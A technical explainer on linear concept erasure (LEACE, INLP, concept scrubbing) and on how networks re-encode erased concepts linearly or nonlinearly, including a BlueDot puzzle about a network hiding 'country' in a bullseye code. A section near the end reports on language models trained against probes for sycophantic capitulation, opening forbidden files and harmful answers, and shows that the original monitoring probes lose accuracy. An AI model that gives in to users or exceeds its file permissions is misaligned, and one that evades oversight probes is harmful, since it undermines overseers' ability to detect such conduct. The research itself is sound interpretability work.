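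In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on oracle-edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends oracle LEACE only for frozen models, whose layers can't learn to use the traces the edit leaves.

### Rerunning amnesic probing

The choice of eraser can change what an experiment appears to show. *LEACE* repeats the amnesic probing of BERT, with part of speech as the concept to erase. Each round of INLP deletes 18 dimensions, one for each part of speech, so 20 rounds delete 360, almost half of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance afterwards. The LEACE eraser deleted 17 dimensions, after which no linear classifier could do better than chance.

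The researchers then applied each eraser to one layer at a time and measured how well BERT filled in missing words. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. An experimenter using only INLP would have concluded that BERT relies on parts of speech mainly in the middle of the network, but much of the damage there probably came from deleting hundreds of other dimensions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) also object that INLP makes random changes to the activations, and they recommend the two methods in their title.

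### Concept scrubbing

Since later layers can make an erased concept linearly decodable again, *LEACE* also introduces concept scrubbing, which applies an eraser at every layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model would fail because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce. Concept scrubbing therefore fits a LEACE eraser on the first layer's activations, applies it, runs the edited activations through to the second layer, and fits a new eraser there, repeating the process for each later layer.

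In 2023, *LEACE* scrubbed part-of-speech information from two families of open language models, LLaMA and Pythia. The erasers were fitted on about four million tokens and tested on another four million. As a control, the paper deleted the same number of random directions. It also tested SAL (spectral attribute removal), which deletes the same covariance directions as LEACE but with an orthogonal projection. The table gives selected results from the paper in bits per byte of text, where lower means better prediction. The last column gives the score from predicting with token frequencies alone.

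| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The researchers take the large increases under LEACE as strong evidence that these models rely on linear information about parts of speech. They attribute SAL's worse scores to unintended damage to other information, and note that they would have overestimated the reliance if they had used only SAL.

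LEACE's own scores may overestimate it too. LEACE and SAL leave the same information when applied to the same activations, so SAL's extra damage must start with frozen layers receiving that information in an unfamiliar form. LEACE reduces this problem without eliminating it. After LEACE scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than token frequencies do. A model that ignored the context could still match those frequencies, so losing information from the context can't explain the whole increase in loss. Some of it must come from layers malfunctioning on inputs they never saw in training.

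Scrubbing also made activations at certain layers of some models grow until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. LEACE can lengthen individual activations (in the worked example it turns (0, 1) into (1, 1)). The researchers fixed the problem by mixing LEACE with SAL wherever the total variance went up. Any such mixture still guards the concept, because both maps send the covariance directions to zero. The increase in variance probably came from rounding error. In exact arithmetic, LEACE can't raise the total variance of its fitting data, since a regression residual never varies more than the original channel.

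Even a perfect scrub doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the concept. A nonlinear block of layers can decode the concept from a difference in the spread of the activations and use it before the next eraser. That eraser then removes only what covaries with the concept.

### A frozen model and a network in training

Projection, applied as a one-off edit, hides a concept from linear probes, which adversarial training often fails to do. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* compares the two methods on BERT fine-tuned to predict professions. Without any erasure, a probe for gender was 96.9% accurate. After fine-tuning with gradient reversal, refitted probes were 99.2% accurate with a linear adversary and 99.6% with a nonlinear one, although both adversaries had ended training near chance. Deleting one direction with R-LACE after ordinary fine-tuning lowered the probe's accuracy to 54.6%, while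 profession accuracy stayed at 85.1%.

That result depends on the layers below the eraser staying fixed after the eraser is fitted. Suppose LEACE is fitted to the worked example, and further training of those layers then changes h₂ from n to n + 0.1z. The old eraser still outputs (h₂, h₂), which now covaries with the concept, so a linear probe can explain about 1% of the concept's variance. If the concept is useful for the task, gradient descent will push this figure up.

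Refitting the eraser at every step blocks that route, at least up to sampling error. But a network can still lower its task loss by making the variance of h₂ depend on z, and an eraser that only equalises means won't remove that dependence. *LEACE* suggests concept scrubbing during training as a next step, and leaves open whether gradient descent would get around it by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

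## Where does the concept go when a network keeps training under a linear eraser?

Fel and colleagues tested what gradient descent does when an eraser stays in place during training. In their small networks, training with an eraser fitted only once moved the concept to a new direction, where a refitted linear probe could read it. When they refitted the eraser every few steps, training strengthened a nonlinear code instead, and the network still predicted about as well as before. In larger models, the concept sometimes disappeared but often stayed linear.

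### An eraser inside an image model

Fel and colleagues built a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which all 2,066 training images show landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, so a network can classify them from either the bird or the background. The test images show each bird on both backgrounds. After ordinary fine-tuning, DINOv2, a pretrained image model, had a worst-group accuracy of only 51.6%, meaning its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

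They then placed LEACE at layer 9 and trained the whole network with it in place. Afterwards, a refitted linear probe for the background had an AUC of 0.59, and a nonlinear one had an AUC above 0.98. A linear probe fitted before the intervention had an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than chance.

LEACE made the mean activations for land and water equal, but the two classes varied in different directions around that mean, like two long, thin clouds of points that cross at their centres to form an X. Any weighted sum of a point's coordinates has the same average in both clouds, but a curved boundary can separate most of the points. A nonlinear probe using only the two directions of greatest variance reached an AUC of 0.842.

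Fel and colleagues say the background moved from the means into the covariances, but their measurements don't establish that training put it there. A nonlinear probe from before the intervention also stayed above 0.98, which suggests that at least part of the nonlinear code already existed and LEACE did not remove it. To find out what training adds, they studied networks small enough to analyse.

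### A fixed eraser and a new direction

Suppose a layer has two channels. Channel h₁ contains a useful feature c, and channel h₂ contains the concept u. The variables c and u are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is c + u and the output is h₁ + h₂, so the output matches the target exactly. An eraser then deletes h₂, and training continues on half the squared error.

1. The output falls to c, so its error on each input is −u.
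2. Let k be the weight with which the layer below writes u into h₁. It starts at 0.
3. The derivative of the loss with respect to k is the average of the error times u, which is −1.
4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises k to 0.1, and h₁ becomes c + 0.1u.

The weights that write u into h₂ receive no gradient, because nothing in h₂ reaches the output any more. The old code therefore stays in h₂, before the eraser, while the network learns a new one in h₁.

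Fel and colleagues prove the general version for a two-layer linear network. The new code grows along the direction the output layer already reads after the projection. Its growth rate is the product of how strongly the output layer reads the surviving directions and how strongly the network's errors covary with the concept. Neither factor depends on how much of the new code exists, so it starts growing at full speed in the first step. The errors covary with the concept because the eraser has just removed information the task requires. If the task didn't require it, the second factor would be zero and nothing would grow back.

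*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) refits LEACE every five epochs while training a network that encodes data for transmission, because with a frozen eraser the encoder can route private information into directions that the eraser doesn't cover. How short the interval must be depends on how fast the concept becomes linearly decodable again. In the linear network, that speed depends on the learning rate and on how much worse the network does at the task without the concept.

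The new code also overlaps with information that the task needs. In the example, h₁ ends up proportional to c + u. A second eraser, fitted to what the output layer now receives, would have to delete h₁ and therefore c as well, whereas the first eraser removed only u.

Most current networks have a residual stream, a running sum to which each block of layers adds its output. Fel and colleagues show that training pushes every block below the eraser in the same way to write the concept in a direction the eraser leaves intact. Only the output weights of the last block before the eraser stop changing along the deleted direction. Earlier blocks can still encode the concept in that direction, since the eraser acts at a single point. Blocks above the eraser can write in the deleted direction again, because no later eraser removes what they write there.

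### How much comes back

If other features partly predict the concept, the network can use them to recover some of its performance. Fel and colleagues solve a simplified case in which every weight learns at the same rate. After the erasure, the network first increases its weight on both the correlated features and the concept. It then shifts weight from the correlated features back to the concept, until it relies on the concept as much as before.

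With a correlation of 0.95, the substitutes reach their greatest weight when the network has regained about 98% of the lost performance and its reliance on the concept is 53% of the original level. With no correlation, the same recovery would require 86% of the original reliance. A short training run can therefore end with much less reliance on the concept than a long one, but only when the concept has good substitutes.

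The direction also moved on Waterbirds, where Fel and colleagues used a penalty instead of an eraser. Their Gradient penalty is the squared derivative of the classifier's output along a background direction, which they estimate by subtracting the mean activation for land from the mean for water. When they held the direction fixed, worst-group accuracy rose, but the difference between the two means turned away from the penalised direction. The output no longer responded to the old direction, and the encoder represented the background along another one.

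### Refitting the eraser during training

Since the new code is linear, refitting the eraser removes it. Fel and colleagues tested repeated refitting in a small residual network with one ReLU block below the eraser and one above it, followed by a linear output. In the version reported in full, the network receives seven independent, normally distributed numbers, one of which is the concept, and predicts a label that depends on all of them. It trains for 10,000 steps without an eraser and 6,000 more with one.

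The eraser deletes the direction that covaries with the concept, not the best linear probe's weight vector, as INLP would.

The researchers measured how well probes could predict the concept from the edited activations. They also fitted a fresh eraser to the current network and measured accuracy on the main task with it applied. If the network relies on a linear code, the fresh eraser should lower accuracy to the best level possible without the concept, or further if it also removes task information.

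| Runs | Eraser refitted | Linear probe's R² | Nonlinear probe's R² | Accuracy after a fresh eraser | Best accuracy with and without the concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One seed | Every 10 steps or fewer | At most 0.014 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.806 and 0.652 |
| One seed | Every 20 steps or more | 0.90 to 0.93 | – | About 0.50 | 0.806 and 0.652 |
| Five seeds | Every 20 steps | 0.12 to 0.27 | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.792 and 0.608 |
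| Five seeds | Never | 1.00 | – | 0.57 to 0.60 | 0.792 and 0.608 |

When the eraser was refit often, linear probes could barely decode the concept, but applying a fresh eraser hardly changed task accuracy. The network was using the concept through a code that the eraser didn't remove. When refits were rare, the linear code returned after each one, and a fresh eraser reduced task accuracy to chance. This is lower than a network could achieve without the concept, because the eraser also deleted task information that shared the concept's direction.

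With an interval of 20 steps, the network still used a linear code in the single-seed runs but switched to a nonlinear one in all five seeds of the other experiment. The best achievable accuracies also differ between the two experiments, so the tasks were not identical. The number of steps that separates "rare" from "frequent" is therefore not fixed, even for networks this small.

In the five-seed runs, the network switched from a linear code to a nonlinear one within the first 800 steps. For the first 500 steps, the linear code grew back between refits, and a linear probe had an average R² of 0.89 to 0.98 just before each refit. Meanwhile, the nonlinear code grew from 8–9% of the activation's typical size to about 27% by step 700. Between steps 600 and 800, accuracy after applying a newly fitted eraser came within 0.01 of the best possible in every seed. In a network whose eraser was never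 refitted, the nonlinear code shrank to 5–6% because the linear code had made it unnecessary.

### Deriving the product code from a ReLU

The nonlinear code is approximately the concept multiplied by other features. A ReLU computes no products, but it contains something close to one. Let b be the concept and a some other feature, and write ReLU(t) as (t + |t|)/2. The part of ReLU(a + b) that changes sign when b does is

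[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)] / 2 = (b + m) / 2, where m(a, b) = (|a + b| − |a − b|) / 2.

For a = 3 and b = 1, m and the left side are both (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and the right side is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. In general, m has the same sign as ab, and its absolute value is the smaller of |a| and |b|, so m equals ab divided by the larger of |a| and |b|. Fel and colleagues call m a compressed product.

If a is −3 instead, m(−3, 1) is −1. So m follows b when a is positive and reverses it when a is negative, as in the XOR code. When a and b are independent and symmetric around zero, m is uncorrelated with b. In (b + m)/2, the b term is the linear code, and a linear eraser can leave the m term behind.

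This can happen with only two ReLU units. Let a be 3 or −3 and b be 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely.

| a | b | ReLU(b + a) | ReLU(b − a) | Difference between the units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Both units have a covariance of 0.5 with b, so the eraser deletes the direction (1, 1). Only the difference between the units remains, and it equals a + m. Its mean is 0 whether b is 1 or −1, so b is linearly guarded. But the difference is 4 or −4 when b is 1, and 2 or −2 when b is −1, so its absolute value still reveals b. This is a one-dimensional version of the disc and the ring, though nobody trained the two units to produce it.

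A real layer contains many units with different weights. Fel and colleagues average over units in which a normally distributed random number s multiplies a, and weight each unit by s. The average is

a × erf(b / (√2 |a|)) ≈ ab / √(πa²/2 + b²),

where erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For a = 3 and b = 1, the two sides are 0.78 and 0.77. Averaging turns the sharp corner in m into a smooth curve but keeps the product in the numerator.

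They then fitted a code of this type to the trained networks, in which the concept is multiplied by a weighted sum of the other features and divided by the length of the whole input vector. It explained 92% to 94% of the variance in the part of the activation that changes sign with the concept. Two or three such products accounted for most of the explained variance.

The network encodes the concept nonlinearly even before training. In a network with random weights, after the direction that covaries with the concept was deleted, a linear probe could not recover the concept, but a nonlinear probe still recovered it with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95. Refitting the eraser during training therefore doesn't create the nonlinear code. Training makes the code about three times as strong and changes the block above so that it decodes the concept.

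### Why a linear head can't use the code

If a linear output layer gives the surviving difference in the table a weight v, the difference contributes 4v, 2v, −4v and −2v to the output. To replace the missing concept, this contribution should be higher on average when b is 1 than when b is −1, but both averages are zero for every v. Fel and colleagues prove the general result for squared error. Immediately after an exact erasure, if the output already makes the best use of the other features, the code's contribution to a linear output has zero covariance with the remaining error. A small change in v therefore doesn't lower the loss to first order, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow.

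A nonlinear block can take the absolute value of the difference with two ReLU units. The result is 4 or 2, and subtracting 3 gives b exactly, so the concept is linearly decodable again from there on. The same thing probably happened in DINOv2, where linear probes could read the background again within two layers of the eraser, though Fel and colleagues say their measurements show information in the covariances, not this exact product.

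One experiment tested the role of the later block by removing it, so that a linear head read the edited activations directly. With refits every 20 steps, accuracy fell to chance (50–51%), and the nonlinear code grew only slightly, to 11–13% of the activation's size. In a similar run with refits every 10 steps, accuracy was at chance because the network could not use the concept, although a nonlinear probe could still predict it with an R² of 0.93.

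(The accuracy is worse than the 61% that the other features alone allow. Each refit also removed some of those features, since the linear code kept growing back along the direction the head used to read them.)

The need for a decoder also explains why the linear code comes back first. The output already reads the direction in which a linear code grows, so the network only has to learn to write the code. For a nonlinear code, it has to learn both to write the code and to decode it. Strengthening a nonlinear code lowers the loss very little until the next block can decode it, and learning to decode it helps very little while it is weak, so both changes begin slowly. Frequent refits keep removing the linear code but not the nonlinear one, so the nonlinear code can accumulate from one refit to the next.

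### When the background disappeared

With LEACE or a plain projection at the last layer of DINOv2, however, neither the original linear probe nor a refitted nonlinear probe could still decode the background. Some of the penalties had the same effect, including one that Fel and colleagues call Gradient × Input. It multiplies the output's derivative along the background direction by the activation's component in that direction, then squares the result.

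This penalty falls to zero if either factor does, so the classifier can stop responding to the background or the encoder can stop representing it. When the direction was refreshed during training, the encoder stopped representing the background, and the average activations on land and on water merged for each type of bird. The plain Gradient penalty contains only the derivative, so it puts little pressure on the encoder to remove the background. The averages stayed apart under that penalty, and the original probe's AUC stayed close to 1.

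Fel and colleagues confirmed the explanation by scaling down the gradient that reaches the encoder through the second factor. At low scales, the background was as readable as after ordinary training. Above a critical scale, the original probe abruptly could no longer read the background. This critical scale was lower when the penalty was stronger.

How often they recomputed the direction mattered here too. When they did so every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. When they did so every 5,000 steps, the background returned between refreshes. Frequent refreshes with Gradient × Input didn't produce a nonlinear code that their probe could read, although frequent refreshes had done so in the small residual network.

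The last layer fed a three-layer classifier, so having a later nonlinear reader isn't enough to make training preserve the concept. The tasks' different needs are probably part of the reason for the difference. In the small network, the concept affects the label and no other input can replace it. On Waterbirds, the bird alone predicts every training label, so a network can drop the background without losing any training accuracy. Fel and colleagues note that their argument about projections doesn't predict this kind of disappearance, and it doesn't explain why LEACE left a nonlinear trace at layer 9 but not at the last layer.

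### Language models in which the concept stayed linear

Fel and colleagues also trained several language models against probes or concept directions. In each case below, the original probe became less accurate, but a refitted linear probe recovered the concept.

| Model | Concept | Original linear probe, before and after | Refitted linear probe, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | Giving in when a user disputes a correct answer | AUC 0.981, then 0.931 | AUC 1.00 |
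| Qwen3.5-9B | Opening a file that the instructions forbid | Balanced accuracy 0.98, then 0.57 | Balanced accuracy 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Harmful answers | AUC 0.87, then 0.58 to 0.64 | AUC 0.84 to 0.86 |

OLMo trained with the Gradient × Input penalty, applied to the model's preference for one answer over another. The Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, with a probe's score subtracted from its reward. Mistral and Llama trained with a loss that pushed down a probe's harmfulness score on their own answers. In the Qwen, Mistral and Llama runs in the table, gradients passed through the probe into the activations. In runs that used the probe's score only as a reward, without this gradient, the original probe kept most or nearly all of its accuracy.

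The harmfulness runs are the closest parallel to frequent refitting. The original probe lost accuracy whether the training probe stayed fixed or the researchers refitted it after every update, but the concept did not become nonlinear in either case. After longer training, a nonlinear probe improved on a refitted linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04. The gain was similar in a control model trained without a penalty on harmfulness, so there was little sign of a new nonlinear code. After 400 updates, Mistral's original probe had an AUC of 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones, while refitted linear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87 across the layers.

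These results are consistent with the experiments on small networks because the language models were trained under a weaker constraint. An eraser forces the class means to be equal. The harmfulness loss only pushes scores down, and it is zero for any score below −1. If harmful answers score 2 and safe ones −2, lowering both scores by 4 brings the loss to zero but leaves the gap between them unchanged. The real runs must have involved more than such a shift, since a shift alone wouldn't change the AUC. The OLMo penalty similarly targets the concept's effect on the output, and the concept can remain linearly encoded despite it.

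Most of the harmfulness experiments were also short, at 50 updates, and used one seed. Since nonlinear codes grew more slowly than linear ones in the small networks, longer training could produce a different result. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for the largest models and training runs.

### Does the architecture favour linear codes?

Concepts may also stay linear partly because nonlinear codes are hard to use. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that a transformer's design makes linear codes necessary. Attention copies information between token positions through fixed linear maps, and the unembedding, also a linear map, turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. If an output score has to depend on a feature in the same way in every context, the feature must affect the activation along the same directions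 each time.

Saurez and colleagues state this as a theorem about "communicable" features, which by their definition a linear map can recover. The theorem therefore describes the geometry of features that are already linearly decodable, and it doesn't show that a network must make every useful feature linearly decodable.

Transformers also contain nonlinear blocks between the attention layers, and these can decode a product as the small network does. Attention doesn't prevent this. A fixed matrix that copies the four XOR points to another position preserves their XOR arrangement unless it collapses one of the directions, so a nonlinear block at that position can still decode them. The argument is much stronger for the final layer, where only the unembedding remains.

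Fel and colleagues credit Gorton's *What would non-linear features actually look like?* (2026) with a related claim, that nonlinear features are hard to use in models that read their features linearly. Their control network with a linear head supports this claim, because its accuracy was no better than chance even though the nonlinear code survived.

Saurez and colleagues tested the role of the readout without any penalty or eraser. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, and replaced its usual linear readout with a small neural network. In some runs this readout was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20% accurate. In others, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe also succeeded. A nonlinear readout therefore allows a nonlinear code but doesn't guarantee one. The activations still contained some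 linear information about the answer even in the runs where the probe was 20% accurate, since guessing among 97 answers would be right only about 1% of the time.

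## Can a small network be trained to hold a concept in a chosen nonlinear shape?

The small networks that Fel and colleagues trained developed a nonlinear code without anyone specifying its shape. In one task of BlueDot's 2026 puzzle, contestants chose the shape themselves. They got networks to store a concept in nested spheres, around a spiral and in a bank of switched neurons, and the networks used these codes. In most cases, a linear probe could still read some of the concept. The evidence comes almost entirely from contestants' forum posts about very small networks, mostly with one training run per design, so small differences between results may be noise.

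### The puzzle network

MiniLM, a frozen sentence encoder, turns a short text into 384 numbers. A five-layer network then uses them to predict eight yes-or-no concepts: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. The puzzle concerns one layer of 64 units, after its ReLU. Linear probes on this layer predict seven of the concepts with about 97% accuracy or more, but one contestant's linear probe for country was right only 44.5% of the time. Small neural networks trained as probes for country reached about 96%, matching the network's own output. Another contestant's linear probes for country were right 99% of the time one layer earlier, 43% at the puzzle layer and 96% one layer later.

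BlueDot lists more than 100 correct submissions, so people who know that a nonlinear code is there can find it without much trouble.

To see the code's shape, one contestant trained a nonlinear probe that first had to compress the 64 numbers into two weighted sums. It predicted country with 97.3% accuracy, so a flat plane inside the layer contains nearly all the information about country. Plotted on that plane, texts that mention a country form four clusters near the centre, and texts that mention no country lie further out. The angle around the centre predicts food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%. The network therefore encodes country in the distance from the centre, and food and sentiment in the angle.

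### Why some contestants found an XOR and others a bullseye

Other contestants described the code as an XOR of country with food, or as the size of the projection onto the food direction. These descriptions agree once we look at the plane from the side. Let f be +1 for texts about food and −1 for the rest, let c be +1 for texts that mention a country and −1 for the rest, and let x be the position along the food direction. An idealised version of the code is

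x = 2f − fc.

| Food | Country | x | Distance from 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | +1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | +3 | 3 |
| No | Yes | −1 | 1 |
| No | No | −3 | 3 |

The sign of x gives food, and the distance |x| = 2 − c gives country. The term fc is the XOR of the two concepts, equal to −1 when exactly one is present and +1 otherwise. Mentioning a country moves a food text to the left and any other text to the right, so the two shifts cancel and the class means are equal. Multiplying x by f makes both shifts go in the same direction, because fx = 2 − c. When a contestant applied this correction to the real activations, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 93%. The two-ReLU example in the discussion of Fel and colleagues has the same structure.

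The XOR is in the activations, not the labels. A contestant checked whether combining any two of the other labels with AND, OR or XOR could predict country. The best of the 63 combinations matched country on 51.2% of texts.

In the full plane, sentiment adds a second dimension, so there are four inner clusters instead of two. The square of the projection onto the food direction predicts country with an AUC of 0.976 by itself. The length of the whole activation, with shorter activations classed as country, gives an AUC of only 0.79 because the other 62 dimensions also contribute to the length.

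One contestant assigned each text to the class with the nearer mean, which was 49.5% accurate. This test is a linear probe, because the boundary between two means is a straight line or flat surface, and it fails because both classes have the same centre. The contestant wrongly concluded that the country texts have no common centre.

### How a linear probe can score below 50%

Accuracies of 43% and 44.5% are oddly low even for a concept that a linear probe supposedly can't decode, because guessing would score about 50%. One contestant counted 746 texts that mention a country out of 1,500. On a test set of that size, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points, so 44.5% would be more than four standard errors below chance.

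The arrangement of the points could cause this. In the earlier one-channel example, h is usually −1 and occasionally 3 when the concept is present, and usually 1 and occasionally −3 when it is absent. Both means are 0. If the occasional value 3 becomes 3.2, the mean of h when the concept is present rises to 0.05, and logistic regression gives h a small positive weight. The fitted probe predicts the concept whenever h is above about 0.025, which is wrong for all the usual values, so its accuracy is 25% even on the data used to fit it.

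The train/test split could also be responsible. If the two class means match over the whole dataset, any difference between them in the training set implies an opposite difference in the test set. The probe then learns a direction that points the wrong way on the test texts.

The probe's accuracy on its own training data would help distinguish these explanations, since an unlucky split should leave training accuracy above 50%. Refitting from ten random starts, as one contestant did, can't distinguish them, because fitting a linear probe is a convex problem and every start leads to nearly the same solution. Whatever the cause, an accuracy this far below chance means that a small linear signal remains. A third contestant measured a linear AUC of 0.487, which is close to chance even if the probe's predictions are flipped.

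### Moving texts in and out of the bullseye

A probe's plane might contain information that the network ignores, so the contestant who found the bullseye edited the activations. Each edit moved a text towards or away from the centre while keeping its angle and the other 62 dimensions fixed. Moving texts without a country inward changed the network's prediction to "country" 82.1% of the time. Moving texts with a country outward changed it to "no country" 99.2% of the time. The other seven predictions changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases. The network therefore uses distance from the centre to predict whether a text has a country.

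The network's boundary between the two answers is an ellipse, not a circle, so points at the same radius can lie inside it in one direction and outside it in another. This may be why inward moves failed more often.

The contestant also computed the gradient of the country output with respect to the layer, which shows the direction in which a small change to the layer would affect the output most. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these gradients. The plane they define overlapped with the probe's plane by 0.757, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random planes about 0.18. The random score is consistent with the overlap being the root-mean-square cosine between the planes. If so, about 57% of the squared length of an arrow in one plane falls within the other, on average. The probe had found much of what the network responds to, but its plane was not exactly the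 same.

In another test, the contestant replaced every text's position in the probe's plane with the average position. Country accuracy fell to 50.1%, while accuracy on the other concepts fell by at most about two points. This does not establish the contestant's conclusion that no usable copy of country remained outside the plane. The average position is close to the centre of the bullseye, where the network predicts "country" most strongly, so the network could predict "country" for nearly every text even if the other 62 dimensions contained a weaker copy. Refitting a nonlinear probe on those dimensions would be a better test.

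### How the linear code disappears and returns

Just before the puzzle layer's ReLU, a linear probe can read country. Most of the signal is in 53 of the 64 units, and a linear probe on those units alone reaches 98.1% accuracy. Their values are negative for nearly every text, so the ReLU sets them to zero and removes the linear copy. A linear probe on the other 11 units reaches only 47.6%. The bullseye already exists before the ReLU, where distance from its centre predicts country with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 94.8% afterwards.

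The next layer makes country linearly decodable again. Its 16 most important units for country each respond to points on the outer side of a line across the plane, and these lines lie in different directions from the centre. The sum of the units' outputs approximates the distance from the centre.

The disc and ring from the first section show how this works. Eight units each compute ReLU(u·h − 1), where the eight directions u are spaced 45 degrees apart. Anywhere in the disc of radius 1, u·h is at most 1, so all eight units output 0. On the ring of radius 2, the outputs add up to between 1.66 and 1.83, depending on the angle. A threshold on this sum separates the classes, so a linear readout of the eight outputs is enough.

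### BlueDot has not explained how it trained the network

As of 5 December 2026, BlueDot says on its puzzle page only that it trained a model to predict the eight features. The page does not mention an adversary, a penalty or any other method of hiding country.

One contestant expects that BlueDot used adversarial training at this layer. Another thinks the network put food and country on one axis to save space. The contestant who later built the spherical shells trained the same type of network on the task loss alone, with three channels of the layer confined to a sphere. A linear probe on the full layer then predicted country with an AUC of 0.9996. This makes the second explanation less likely, because nothing about the task seems to stop the network from encoding country linearly.

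The 53 inactive units also suggest a penalty on the activations after the ReLU. A unit that is off for every text passes no gradient back, so once a penalty has switched it off, neither the penalty nor the task changes the weights that feed it. The unit's linear copy of country can then survive in its value before the ReLU. This is consistent with an anti-linear objective but doesn't prove that BlueDot used one.

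### Letting an adversary find the shape

The simplest way to build a new code is to hide the concept from a linear adversary and accept whatever shape results. One contestant gave the country concept two dedicated channels and trained them with gradient reversal. Before the adversary was active, a linear probe had an AUC of about 0.78. By the end of training, the linear probe's AUC was 0.519 and a nonlinear probe's was 0.974, while all eight outputs were at least 94.9% accurate. The texts that mention a country had split into two patches, with the other texts in a band between them. This is the puzzle's code along one axis with the classes swapped, since the texts that mention a country now lie further from the centre.

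The contestant then added a loss that pulled the country texts towards two chosen discs. The texts merged into a single cloud instead, and the linear AUC rose to 0.650. The contestant suspects that no arrangement could satisfy the task, the adversary and the shape loss together. But the previous run had already produced two patches with a linear AUC close to chance, so two discs should be possible.

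The contestant's other explanation, that the loss pulls every point towards both discs with equal weight, is more convincing. If a loss adds the squared distances to centres at −2 and +2, the total for a point at x is 2x² + 8, which is lowest at 0, halfway between the centres. A loss that specifies a shape has to spread the points over it without pulling each point towards every part at once.

### Building shells and a spiral

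The contestant who built the spherical shells solved this problem by matching whole groups of points. The design reserved three of the layer's 64 channels for country. In one version, texts with a country lie on an inner sphere and the rest lie on an outer sphere with the same centre. In the other, texts with a country lie close to a one-turn helix and the rest surround it at a greater distance. Both groups cover the same directions or the same stretch of helix, so their means are equal and they differ only in their distance from the centre or the helix.

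The labels don't specify where on the sphere a particular text should go, so training sampled target points from the sphere and used optimal transport to pair them with the network's points. Optimal transport chooses the pairing with the smallest total squared distance, and every target must be paired. If the targets are −1 and +1 and the network puts two texts at +1, a loss based on the nearest target would be zero, because both texts are exactly on a target. Optimal transport has to pair one of them with −1, at a squared distance of 4, and this pushes the points apart.

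The contestant added the losses in stages. In the table, shape AUC measures how well distance within the three channels predicts country. The effect is how much the network's country score changes, in log-odds, when target points for "country" replace target points for "no country" in those channels.

| Shape and training stage | Shape AUC | Linear AUC, whole layer | AUC, other 61 channels | Effect | Mean task AUC |
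| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sphere: task loss only | 0.2021 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.02 | 0.9975 |
| Sphere: cover the shape | 0.5585 | 0.9993 | 0.9981 | 0.02 | 0.9974 |
| Sphere: match each class | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.02 | 0.9962 |
| Sphere: GFAL | 0.9997 | 0.5743 | 0.5758 | 3.08 | 0.9799 |
| Sphere: GFAL+ | 0.9997 | 0.6204 | 0.5728 | 3.50 | 0.9674 |
| Helix: task loss only | 0.1182 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.04 | 0.9963 |
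| Helix: cover the shape | 0.3095 | 0.9994 | 0.9994 | 0.04 | 0.9975 |
| Helix: match each class | 0.9996 | 0.9997 | 0.9996 | 0.04 | 0.9949 |
| Helix: GFAL | 0.9940 | 0.6710 | 0.6071 | 1.90 | 0.9739 |
| Helix: GFAL+ | 0.9927 | 0.5992 | 0.5681 | 2.69 | 0.9576 |

With the task loss alone, the shape AUCs were far below 0.5, so distance already contained information about country, but in the opposite order to the one intended. Training the points to cover the shape spread them out but did not specify where each class belonged. The next stage matched each class to its own targets and added losses on each text's distance, which produced the intended shapes almost perfectly.

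The network still made almost no use of the three channels, since an effect of 0.02 changes the odds of "country" by only about 2%. The later layers could keep reading country from the other 61 channels. Someone who plotted only those three channels would have seen two clean spheres and might have concluded that the network stored country that way.

### Making the later layers read the shape

The next stage, GFAL (Geometry Functional and Anti-Linear), brought back the loss for covering the shape and added several others at once:

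- A linear adversary with gradient reversal reads the whole layer.
- A squared-correlation penalty covers every channel.
- A causal loss swaps target points into the three channels, rewards the right change in the country score and penalises changes in the other seven.
- A tail-fitting step freezes the earlier layers and trains the later ones to predict country from the three channels. In half of this training signal, the other 61 channels are replaced by their average, so they can't help to tell one text from another.

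In the sphere network, the linear AUC fell to 0.57, while the shape AUC hardly changed. The effect rose to 3.08, which multiplies the odds of "country" by about 22.

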